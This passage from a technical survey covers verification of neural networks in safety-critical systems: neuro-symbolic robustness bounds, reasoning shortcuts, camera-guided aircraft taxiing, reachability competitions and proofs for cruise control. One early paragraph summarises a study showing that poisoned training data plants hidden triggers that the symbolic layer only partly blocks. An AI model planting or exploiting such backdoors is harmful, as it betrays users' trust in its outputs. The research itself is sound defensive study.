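Manginas and colleagues describe their verification method as the first approximate, relaxation-based one for probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems. Earlier work had already provided guarantees for such systems. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) bounded how far each network's probability could move, then used those bounds to limit how far the result of the reasoning could move. They proved that checking the reasoning part is at least as hard as counting, and derived bounds for Markov logic networks,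 in which rules carry weights and a violation makes a conclusion less likely rather than impossible. *CARE* (2022) certifies a similar design by randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and derives a guarantee from how the classifier responds.

Yang and colleagues also argued that reasoning can make a system more robust. If an attacker makes one network detect a cat, the rule "a cat is an animal" lowers the probability of "cat" unless the attacker also fools the network that detects animals. On a primate recognition task, they reported certified robustness above 50% even with half the networks under attack.

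This protection depends on the rule. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tested networks trained on data that an attacker had manipulated so that a hidden trigger in the input produces an answer of the attacker's choice. The networks still learned the trigger, and the symbolic layer blocked only the answers that the logic ruled out.

In more recent theoretical work, Gutierrez (2026) extends the approach to several decision-makers by combining neural networks, probabilistic logic and game theory. The paper shows that computing a player's payoff in a one-shot game amounts to weighted model counting.

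### Reasoning shortcuts

A proof that the rule is robust assumes that the output called "red" responds to red lights. This assumption can be false even when the proof is valid and the system is accurate. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. The system predicts the right labels and obeys its rules but has learned the wrong concepts.

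Shortcuts arise because developers often train neuro-symbolic systems only on final answers, since labelling every concept in every image is expensive. If the object detector is trained on images labelled only "must brake" or "may accelerate", it can answer perfectly without identifying the objects correctly. It must still recognise when a scene has neither a red light nor a car. But it can interpret a scene with a red light, a car or both as any of those three combinations, because they all require braking. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of interpreting the scenes give perfect answers, but only one is correct.

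Marconato and colleagues prove that when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer under the rules, even unlimited training data can fail to single out the right detector. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a solution that achieves the best possible score on the training data but does not match the true concepts. An undertrained network would have a lower score.

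A verifier can't detect the problem either. If the detector swaps its two outputs and reports 0.8 for the red light and 0.6 for the car, p is still 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.724. The bounds don't change, so the verifier proves the same property for both detectors.

The swap becomes dangerous when someone uses the detector with another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. A detector that confuses pedestrians with red lights would send the ambulance towards pedestrians, and the verifier could prove that this decision is robust to small changes in the image. Marconato and colleagues list neuro-symbolic verification among the applications at risk, citing Manginas and colleagues.

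The team trained the networks in the experiments above on direct labels for digits, red lights and cars, so the objection applies only when the method is used on the many systems trained without such labels.

In some tasks, a little extra supervision can stop a network from misreading digits while still getting their sums right. Suppose the training data consist of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding one pair of 4s with the label 8 forces it to read a 4 as 4, and therefore a 5 as 5. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) automates this process. A solver lists every alternative reading that satisfies the constraints, and an algorithm adds constraints until only the intended reading remains. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves such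 ambiguities with a single labelled image of each digit.

More "must brake" labels would not help with the traffic rule, because the rule treats red lights and cars exactly alike. Developers need either images labelled with the concepts themselves or another rule that distinguishes red lights from cars. Checking the detector on labelled images is also the most direct way to find a shortcut before relying on a proof.

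### What a probability above 0.5 allows

Even with perfectly learned concepts, p > 0.5 is a weak safety claim. Suppose the outputs are 0.3 for brake, 0.7 for accelerate, 0.7 for a red light and 0 for a car in front. The car would accelerate although the detector reports a red light. Yet

p = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.51

and the image passes. The reason is easier to see in another form of the same formula:

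p = 1 − accelerate × (probability of a red light or a car)

The test fails only if this product is at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the product would have to be below 0.25, so the two factors could not both be 0.5 or more. The car could then never accelerate when, according to the detector, a red light or a car was more likely than not. Raising the threshold requires no change to the verifier, but fewer images would pass, and the example with a lower bound of 0.612 would fail.

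As with specification networks, the proof can't correct an error that both networks share, even with a higher threshold. If both miss a red light, the outputs might be 0.95 for accelerate and 0.05 for each of the other three. Then p is about 0.91, and the car drives through the light.

The probability p comes from the networks' confidence in a single image, so it also doesn't measure how often the car breaks the rule on the road. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents a method that comes closer to measuring this. The method starts from a probability distribution over inputs and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a given kind of output. Applying it to a camera would first require a realistic distribution of road scenes.

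## An aircraft steered along a taxiway by camera

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centre line. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each picture how many metres the aircraft is from the line and how many degrees its nose points away from the line's direction. A controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position.

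Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took two safety requirements from their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Both requirements concern position and heading, but TaxiNet's input is an image of 360 by 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers. A proof would need a formula for the image the camera takes at each position. Nobody has such a formula, and the same position looks different in rain, at dusk or after a tyre has left a skid mark.

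Researchers have used three substitutes for the camera, and each leads to a different kind of claim:

| Substitute | What the analysis establishes |
|---|---|
| A second network that generates pictures | The aircraft stays on the runway for every picture this network can produce |
| Error rates measured on test pictures | The probability of leaving the taxiway, if errors occur at the measured rates |
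| A limit on the estimation error, taken from recorded runs | The vehicle stays within a computed region, with a stated confidence such as 95% |

### Generated pictures

The first approach comes from Sydney Katz (not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generator, a network that makes pictures, against a second network trained to tell its pictures from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two hidden variables between −1 and 1, which represent everything else that changes the picture, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view.

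The verifier treats the generator and the control network as one network, as in the competition benchmark with generated road scenes. Here, the combined network has only four inputs.

The proof still required drastic simplifications. The 10,000 training pictures came from a flight simulator and covered one 200-metre stretch of runway. The team reduced each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, about 1/1,700 as many numbers as the original, and replaced the generator with a smaller ReLU network that approximates it. They also found that the generator often made faulty pictures when a hidden variable was close to −1 or 1, so they allowed only values from −0.8 to 0.8, which excludes 36% of the possible combinations. The LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP comes from the same taxiing problem and uses the same range.

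The controller sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated position in metres and θ the estimated heading in degrees. If the aircraft is 2 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, a perfect estimate gives a turn of 1.48 degrees back towards the line.

Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the hidden variables. They used these ranges to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, a simple form of reachability analysis. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The result was inconclusive for starts near an edge with the nose pointing outwards. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere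 on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

This method loses some precision at every step because it combines the extreme steering angles of a cell with the extreme positions in it, even when the two can't occur together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) addresses the problem by composition and unrolling, treating several rounds of the loop as one large network.

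A larger problem, as with the road scenes, is that the guarantee covers only generated pictures. Katz and colleagues measured how well these match the training pictures by computing the distance from each training picture to the nearest one the generator can make. This helps in choosing between generators, but even when the distance is small, the control network might react differently to the real picture. The researchers suggest combining the generator with small pixel changes in future work. If the permitted changes were at least as large as the measured distances, the proof would cover the training pictures, though still not every picture from a real runway.

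### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the pictures with probabilities of error. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions, sorted the positions into five zones and the headings into three, and counted how often the network confused one zone or heading with another. They used the share of pictures from zone A that TaxiNet placed in zone B as the probability of that mistake.

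Replacing the camera and the network with these probabilities turns the whole system into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The tool PRISM can then calculate the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. The model's size doesn't depend on the number of neurons in TaxiNet, and an analysis of 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

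A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Merging the five position zones into three gives these rates:

| True zone | Pictures | Read as left | Read as centre | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3,091 | 0.404 | 0.595 | 0.001 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 |
| Right | 3,933 | 0.001 | 0.323 | 0.676 |

Suppose the aircraft moves by two made-up rules:

- In the centre, it stays there if TaxiNet reads "centre". If TaxiNet reads "right", the controller steers left and the aircraft enters the left zone, and the reverse happens if it reads "left".
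- In a side zone, the nose still points outwards. The aircraft returns to the centre if TaxiNet reads the zone correctly, and otherwise leaves the taxiway.

An aircraft that starts in the centre needs at least two mistakes to leave. The probability that it leaves within two steps is

0.148 × 0.596 + 0.010 × 0.324 = 0.091

To leave in exactly three steps, it must stay in the centre once and then make the same two mistakes. The probability of leaving within three steps is therefore

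0.091 + 0.842 × 0.091 = 0.168

Nearly all of this risk is on the left. When the aircraft is in the centre, TaxiNet misclassifies it as being on the right fifteen times as often as on the left. These errors steer the aircraft left, where TaxiNet's position estimates are least accurate. A single accuracy figure, such as TaxiNet's 62% across the five zones, would not show this.

The published model also includes the heading, and its aircraft can drift further before it leaves the taxiway, so these percentages don't apply to the real system. But the published result also describes average behaviour on pictures like those in the test set, and it doesn't rule out any particular accident.

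The measured rates are uncertain. TaxiNet mistook none of the 398 pictures taken from the far left for the right side, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. A true rate of 0.75% would be consistent with the data at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals that reflect the number of pictures behind each rate. FACT could not get beyond four steps in two hours, and even to get that far they had to leave out the mistakes that never occurred in the data.

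### Error limits with a stated confidence

The third approach treats each estimate as the true value plus an error. If the verifier has a limit on the error, it doesn't need pictures. With the steering rule above, errors of at most 1 metre and 5 degrees can change the steering angle by at most 0.74 + 2.2 = 2.94 degrees. A symbolic tool can then follow every path that these errors allow.

A statistical method called conformal prediction can derive such a limit from recorded runs, although nobody can prove one for a camera in the open air. Engineers might record 99 runs, note the largest error in each and sort these errors by size. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding the 95th smallest recorded error. The method makes no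 assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

If the network is accurate in most places and poor in a few, a single limit for the whole run is looser than necessary in most places. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the vehicle's states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each. The permitted failure probabilities must add up to 5%. With five equal shares, each limit must hold with 99% confidence, which takes at least 99 recorded runs. An optimiser chooses the regions so that the limits are tight where the vehicle spends most time, and also early in the run, because early errors grow. The verification tool Verisig then uses the limits to compute which states the system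 can reach.

The team has not applied the method to TaxiNet. Its main test is Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which has to gain speed by rolling back first. A network estimates the car's position from a picture, and the controller receives the true speed. In a longer study, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, compared their limits with earlier ones that vary with time instead of position:

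| | Limits by region | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the computed ranges | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Model racing car: area of the computed ranges | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Model racing car: smallest distance from a wall | 21 cm | 20 cm |

These are the best results by size of the computed ranges, except in the last row, which gives each method's best distance. On Mountain Car, the regions help a good deal but take five times as much computing time. On the racing car, which uses a laser scanner, they improve the area by half a percent.

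A new run therefore has a probability of at least 95% of staying within the computed ranges from start to finish, so an error may exceed its limit in up to one run in twenty. Such a run need not end in an accident, but the proof doesn't cover it. Aviation would need far higher confidence, which requires far more data. Reducing the permitted failures to one run in a million would mean recording at least 999,999 runs.

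### Errors that last longer than one picture

The Markov chain draws the error for each picture independently, but causes of error such as low sun or a wet surface often last for many pictures.

In the three-zone example, suppose that on 14.8% of runs something shifts TaxiNet's readings one zone to the right, so that it reads the centre as "right" and the left zone as "centre". On another 1% of runs the shift goes the other way, and on the rest TaxiNet always recognises the centre. The table of error rates can stay the same, because it records how often each mistake occurs but not which mistakes occur together. However, every run with a shift now leaves the taxiway at the second step, so the risk rises from 9.1% to 15.8%.

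After that the risk stops growing, while the original model's risk reaches 16.8% at the third step. The same table is therefore compatible with very different risks, and assuming independent errors can make the system look more or less dangerous than it is.

The other two approaches avoid this problem. Geng and colleagues take the largest error from each run within a region, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. The proof by Katz and colleagues allows the hidden variables to take any allowed value at each step, so it covers even the worst possible sequence of generated pictures.

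### When conditions change

None of the three approaches is robust to distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed distribution of images. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

Conformal limits require only that the recorded runs match later use. Waite and colleagues trained the network on pictures without blur but blurred the pictures in their recorded runs, and the limits were still valid because they were calculated from the blurred runs. If the blur had appeared only after the calculation, the 95% coverage would no longer have been guaranteed. Even a new controller can invalidate the limits, since it takes the vehicle to different places. Waite and colleagues have not yet solved this problem or that of moving from simulation to a real vehicle.

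One remedy is to analyse each set of conditions separately. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error tables for TaxiNet in bright and dark scenes, then studies sequences in which the light changes. The analysis showed that safety depended on the light, which could not be seen from a single table for all pictures. For example, if a network misreads 2% of pictures by day and 20% by night, its error rate over an even mixture is 11%, which is wrong for both day and night journeys.

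This helps only with conditions that someone thought of in advance. Zheng and colleagues recommend also specifying the conditions under which a perception component's output is reliable, and having the component report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold.

### Checks while the aircraft is moving

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check of this kind to TaxiNet. They used labelled pictures to extract rules about which neuron values tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a new picture matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Other designs could slow the aircraft, alert an operator or switch to a safe controller.

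The check rejected 17.9% of the test pictures. On the rest, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. With these new rates, the two-step calculation gives a risk of 4.6% instead of 9.1%, mainly because TaxiNet makes fewer mistakes in the centre. The probability of failure also fell in the published model.

The model also predicts that the system will almost never abort. If each picture failed the check independently, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But the ten pictures are taken moments apart in the same light, so glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next nine too. The real system might therefore abort much more often.

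### Contracts for perception

Some perception errors are more dangerous than others, and the verifier can determine which. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, start from an invariant, a condition that remains true at every step if perception is perfect. A perception contract is a set of pairs, each with a true state and an estimate of it, such that the invariant still holds after the controller acts on the estimate.

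If the invariant in the three-zone example is that the aircraft is on the taxiway, any reading is acceptable in the centre, because a mistake there only moves the aircraft into a side zone. The contract therefore requires a correct reading only in the side zones. TaxiNet does best in the centre, where any reading meets the contract. In the left zone, it breaks the contract in 60% of the pictures.

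The safety argument then has two parts. The first is that the system is safe whenever perception meets the contract, which a logic solver can prove. The second is that perception does meet the contract. As with the detection of stop signs, nobody can prove this, so Astorga and colleagues rely on extensive testing. In the example of the car in the crosswind, the sensor's maximum error of 0.25 metres served as the contract, and the proof assumed it.

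Writing a contract by hand is difficult, so they generate one from labelled pictures. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that includes all observed pairs of true state and estimate. A verifier checks whether the formula preserves the invariant and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample for the next attempt. They did this for a vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Hsieh, Li and colleagues had earlier used a similar method in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* to build approximations of perception from safety requirements and data.

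A contract also makes test drives more informative. A car may misjudge its position on a dry road and still stay in its lane, so it passes a test based only on accidents. Checking the same drive against the contract shows that the error would have been dangerous at another speed or on a wet road. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a related kind of contract to find the range of lighting and other conditions in which a landing system remains stable.

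This check requires the aircraft's true position. A test vehicle can get it from special sensors, but an aircraft in service may not have it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a safety monitor for TaxiNet that uses only the network's estimates.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, instead reverse the contract. For each estimate, they work out which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. This prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the original system was unsafe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to the reversed contract, which they had learned from data and which did not always include the true state.

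Acting on the most dangerous state works well for the distance to a car ahead, because assuming the shorter distance is always cautious. It would often fail on the three-zone taxiway, because the reading "centre" can occur when the aircraft is on the left or the right. A turn that saves an aircraft on the left would push one on the right off the taxiway.

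## Adaptive cruise control: safety of a vehicle over time

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when the vehicle ahead gets too close. If a neural network controls the car and issues a command every tenth of a second, it issues 36,000 commands in an hour. Each command changes the distance and speed at which the next one takes effect.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's command is always within 0.1 m/s² of the ideal acceleration. If later commands didn't compensate, a constant error of that size would put the car 5 centimetres from its ideal position after one second and 180 metres from it after a minute. A good controller does compensate, because its next input includes the changed gap, but a proof about single decisions doesn't show whether the controller compensates enough.

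The ACAS Xu networks show that this matters in practice. Each property that *Reluplex* proved for them concerns a single advisory, and Bak and Tran reported in 2022 that early versions of the networks were unsafe in closed loop.

### Enclosing every possible drive

For each control step, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. The tool bounds the network's commands over the current set, uses the equations of motion to compute the next set, and repeats from that set. If no set contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for all the steps computed.

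The difficulty is that the sets tend to grow even when the system is settling down. Let d be the difference between the actual gap and the desired one, in metres, and s the speed at which d changes. With one decision per second, a simple controller might produce

d′ = d + s, s′ = −0.5d

Start with d and s anywhere between −1 and 1, and compare the true limits with those from a tool that keeps one interval for d and another for s:

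| Step | True limit on d | True limit on s | Interval limit on d | Interval limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |

After one step, d can be 2 only if s is −0.5, so the error is already shrinking. The intervals also allow d = 2 with s = 0.5, which can't happen, and the next step is computed from a set that includes this impossible state. In the long run, the intervals grow by about 37% per step, while the true set shrinks by about 29%.

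Practical tools therefore use shapes that preserve the link between d and s. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of the zonotopes described earlier. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which express each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that bounds the error. Tools can also split the starting set and follow each piece separately.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

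ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition, without a ranking, for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural network controllers, in which four tools were tried on 12 benchmarks. The previous year's report, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), lists five tools.

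In the cruise-control task, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 m/s and suddenly brakes at roughly 2 m/s². The following car starts at about 30 m/s and is controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons. For five seconds, or 50 decisions, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does.

The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on this and five other tasks:

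| Task | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| The same robot, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | only from a smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |
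| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The cruise-control property is weaker than it looks, because a controller that never brakes would satisfy it. By the equations in the report, the lead car covers about 139 metres in the five seconds. A following car that held 30.2 m/s would cover 151 metres, so the gap would shrink from 79 metres to 67 at worst, which is still more than the 52 metres required at that speed. The gap would fall below the required distance only after about 6.6 seconds, and the cars would collide after about ten.

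How a controller is trained greatly affects how easily a tool can enclose the states the system can reach. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary robot controller, but only 25 for the robust one, which was trained on whole sets of states.

The cart is hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after it shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

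The docking task remained unsolved for another year. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-linear form of this rule. The task also requires tight bounds, because at the worst starting point the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the permitted starting velocities.

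A small change in the model can reverse a verification result. immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously rather than at fixed intervals, and it found a violation in a pendulum task that the other three tools verified.

A violation may also be unavoidable, whatever the network advises. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. In the benchmark, an aircraft that is already sinking starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and must stay more than 100 feet above it for ten seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations when the aircraft sinks at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. No advice could have prevented them. Even at the slower rate, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and uses the strongest upward acceleration in the model, a third of gravity, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. These violations are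 not near-collisions, because the two aircraft are at least 15 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation.

### An envelope from braking distances

A car needs a safety guarantee with no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to get one by dividing the proof between a person and a verifier. The person proves that every controller within certain limits, called a control envelope, is safe for all time. The verifier then proves that the network stays within the envelope.

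The first proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems in which a program makes decisions and differential equations describe the motion in between. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of α. For cruise control, the claim has the form

start condition → [(controller; motion for at most T seconds)*] gap > 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", so the claim covers trips of any length. "Controller" stands for any command the envelope allows. The proof is by induction, as it was for the car in the crosswind, but the motion between decisions is now continuous. Users write such proofs in the interactive theorem prover KeYmaera X.

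Braking distances are enough to derive the envelope by hand. Let p be the gap, w the speed at which it is closing, and B the strongest braking. The lead car drives at constant speed. Full braking takes w/B seconds to stop the gap from closing, and uses up w²/(2B) metres. The car can still avoid a crash only if

w² ≤ 2Bp

This condition must also hold at the next decision, up to T seconds later. If the network commands an acceleration a, the closing speed will then be w + aT and the gap p − wT − aT²/2. As long as the gap is still closing at that point, the command is safe if

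(w + aT)² ≤ 2B(p − wT − aT²/2)

For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², decides every 0.1 seconds and is closing at 20 m/s, this gives:

| Gap now | Command | Gap after 0.1 s | Braking distance then | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 27.99 m | 25.50 m | yes |
| 27.5 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 25.49 m | 25.50 m | no |
| 27.5 m | hold speed | 25.50 m | 25.00 m | yes |
| 26 m | hold speed | 24.00 m | 25.00 m | no |
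| 26 m | brake fully | 24.04 m | 23.04 m | yes |

Full braking is always allowed because it preserves the spare distance, which is 1 metre in this example. Within the envelope, the network can choose any action, so it can learn to drive comfortably or save fuel.

### A query with squares in it

A counterexample is now a state from which the car can still brake in time and a command after which it no longer can:

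w² ≤ 2Bp ∧ (w + aT)² > 2B(p − wT − aT²/2)

where a is the network's output for p and w. The query concerns a single decision, so no error builds up from step to step. But it contains w² and, once multiplied out, a times w. The verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues accepted only linear conditions.

The Mosaic algorithm first encloses each curve between straight pieces. For example, for B = 100 and closing speeds up to 100, it can replace "the gap is at least w²/200" with a stricter condition that the gap is at least 50 for speeds above 50, and at least 12.5 otherwise. It then cuts the input space into non-overlapping tiles, so that an ordinary verifier can handle each tile as a linear problem without analysing any region twice. Cruise control needed 20 such problems. For one set of aircraft advisories, Mosaic reduced up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions to about 19,000 problems.

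Approximating the condition with linear pieces can produce false alarms. The ReLU network is linear in a region around each counterexample, so Mosaic substitutes that linear formula for the network and passes the original condition, with its squares, to a logic solver. The resulting problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs. The method is therefore complete, although its worst-case running time is still exponential.

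### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, N³V, on a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs. N³V found the network unsafe after 87 seconds. About 3% of the states led to unsafe commands, and simulations started from these states ended in crashes. The team retrained the network, starting more of the practice drives in the unsafe regions. After two rounds of retraining, N³V proved the network safe in 124 seconds everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

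Six general-purpose solvers failed to settle either version of the network. The team also tried four reachability tools on only 0.009% of the states. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. The comparison favours N³V, since the team chose the settings for the other tools, but the gap makes sense because even a slightly loose enclosure includes crashes at the edge of the envelope, where the car has to brake fully.

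The model is unrealistic. Teuber and colleagues set the maximum braking and acceleration to 100, which in metres and seconds is about ten times gravity. The lead car also never changes speed, so the theorem doesn't cover the sudden braking in the ARCH-COMP task. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s, 2 metres apart. The gap isn't closing, so the envelope's condition holds. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 0.1 seconds later, the follower needs 3 metres more to stop and hits the lead car. A realistic envelope would have to include the lead car's braking, which would make the derivation longer but wouldn't change the method.

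For aircraft, the team could reuse an envelope that already had a safety proof in differential dynamic logic. They checked VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs against intruders in level flight. These networks are larger than those in ARCH-COMP. The analysis covered height differences up to 8,000 feet and took about 28 hours.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
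| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

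In one case, a network switched from a climb advisory to a descent advisory, and six seconds later the aircraft came dangerously close. Unlike the ARCH-COMP violations, this near-collision was avoidable. The "safe" results in the table are also limited, because the analysis ignored clear-of-conflict advisories. With climbing or descending intruders, the team found counterexamples even for the two safe cases.

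A third experiment shows that crash-free testing is weak evidence of safety. The team trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. These commands are dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when a simulator draws each gust at random.

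General verifiers have begun to accept non-linear conditions as well. The 2026 VNN-COMP included a benchmark called non-linear adaptive cruise control, with one network and 50 properties. It may come from this line of work, but Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of it and do not say who proposed it. With a time limit of about 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN settled all 50, Vibecheck and PyRAT 49 each, n2v 39 and NNV 19. As mentioned earlier, two tools appear to have earned points for contradictory answers on this benchmark.

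### Certificates that a network learns

Someone has to find the envelope, and for many machines nobody knows a formula like the one for braking distance. A second network can learn a substitute for it, called a certificate. One kind is a barrier function b, which separates the states the system can reach from the forbidden ones. If F(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, a verifier has to prove three conditions:

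- b(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- b(x) > 0 for every forbidden state x.
- If b(x) ≤ 0, then b(F(x)) ≤ 0.

Together, the conditions imply that the system never enters a forbidden state. For cruise control, a barrier function can be derived by hand from the envelope, b = w² − 2Bp. In the example with a gap of 26 metres, b is 400 − 416 = −16. Full braking keeps b at −16, while holding speed raises it to 16 and violates the last condition.

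A Lyapunov function V proves more, namely that the system settles at a target. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and V(F(x)) must be smaller than V(x) for every other x in the region. The example with the growing intervals has one:

V = (d + s)² + s²

After one step, V becomes (0.5d + s)² + 0.25d², which is half its previous value. The error therefore converges to zero from any starting state. V is at most 5 at the start, so d can never exceed 3.2 metres. This bound is looser than the true maximum of 2 metres, but it holds for all time, whereas the interval bound had passed 3.2 metres after three steps.

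Users don't have to trust how a certificate was trained, because the verifier finds a counterexample if the learned function violates one of the conditions. However, the conditions must hold across a whole region of states, not just near one input as in local robustness. Dividing each dimension of that region into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for two dimensions, a million for six and a trillion for twelve.

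The certificates in VNN-COMP 2026 have two to six state dimensions. Each file in the cersyve benchmark combines a certificate, a controller and the equations of motion in a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The specification requires the certificate to rule out forbidden states and the system to stay inside the set the certificate describes. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

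Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each instance covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 instances and refuted the other 12, and no other tool proved any. Ladner and colleagues explain that a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's motion so that the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation. Extending them to the original equations would require bounding the difference between the two and showing that V decreases by more than that bound.

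### Time, dimension and the physical model

| | Reachability | Envelope | Learned certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | up to 20 s in ARCH-COMP, or 40 s from a reduced starting set | unlimited | unlimited |
| State variables | up to 12 | 2 for the car, 3 for the aircraft | 2 to 6 in VNN-COMP |
| Source of the safety argument | the tool computes it | a person proves it | a network learns it |
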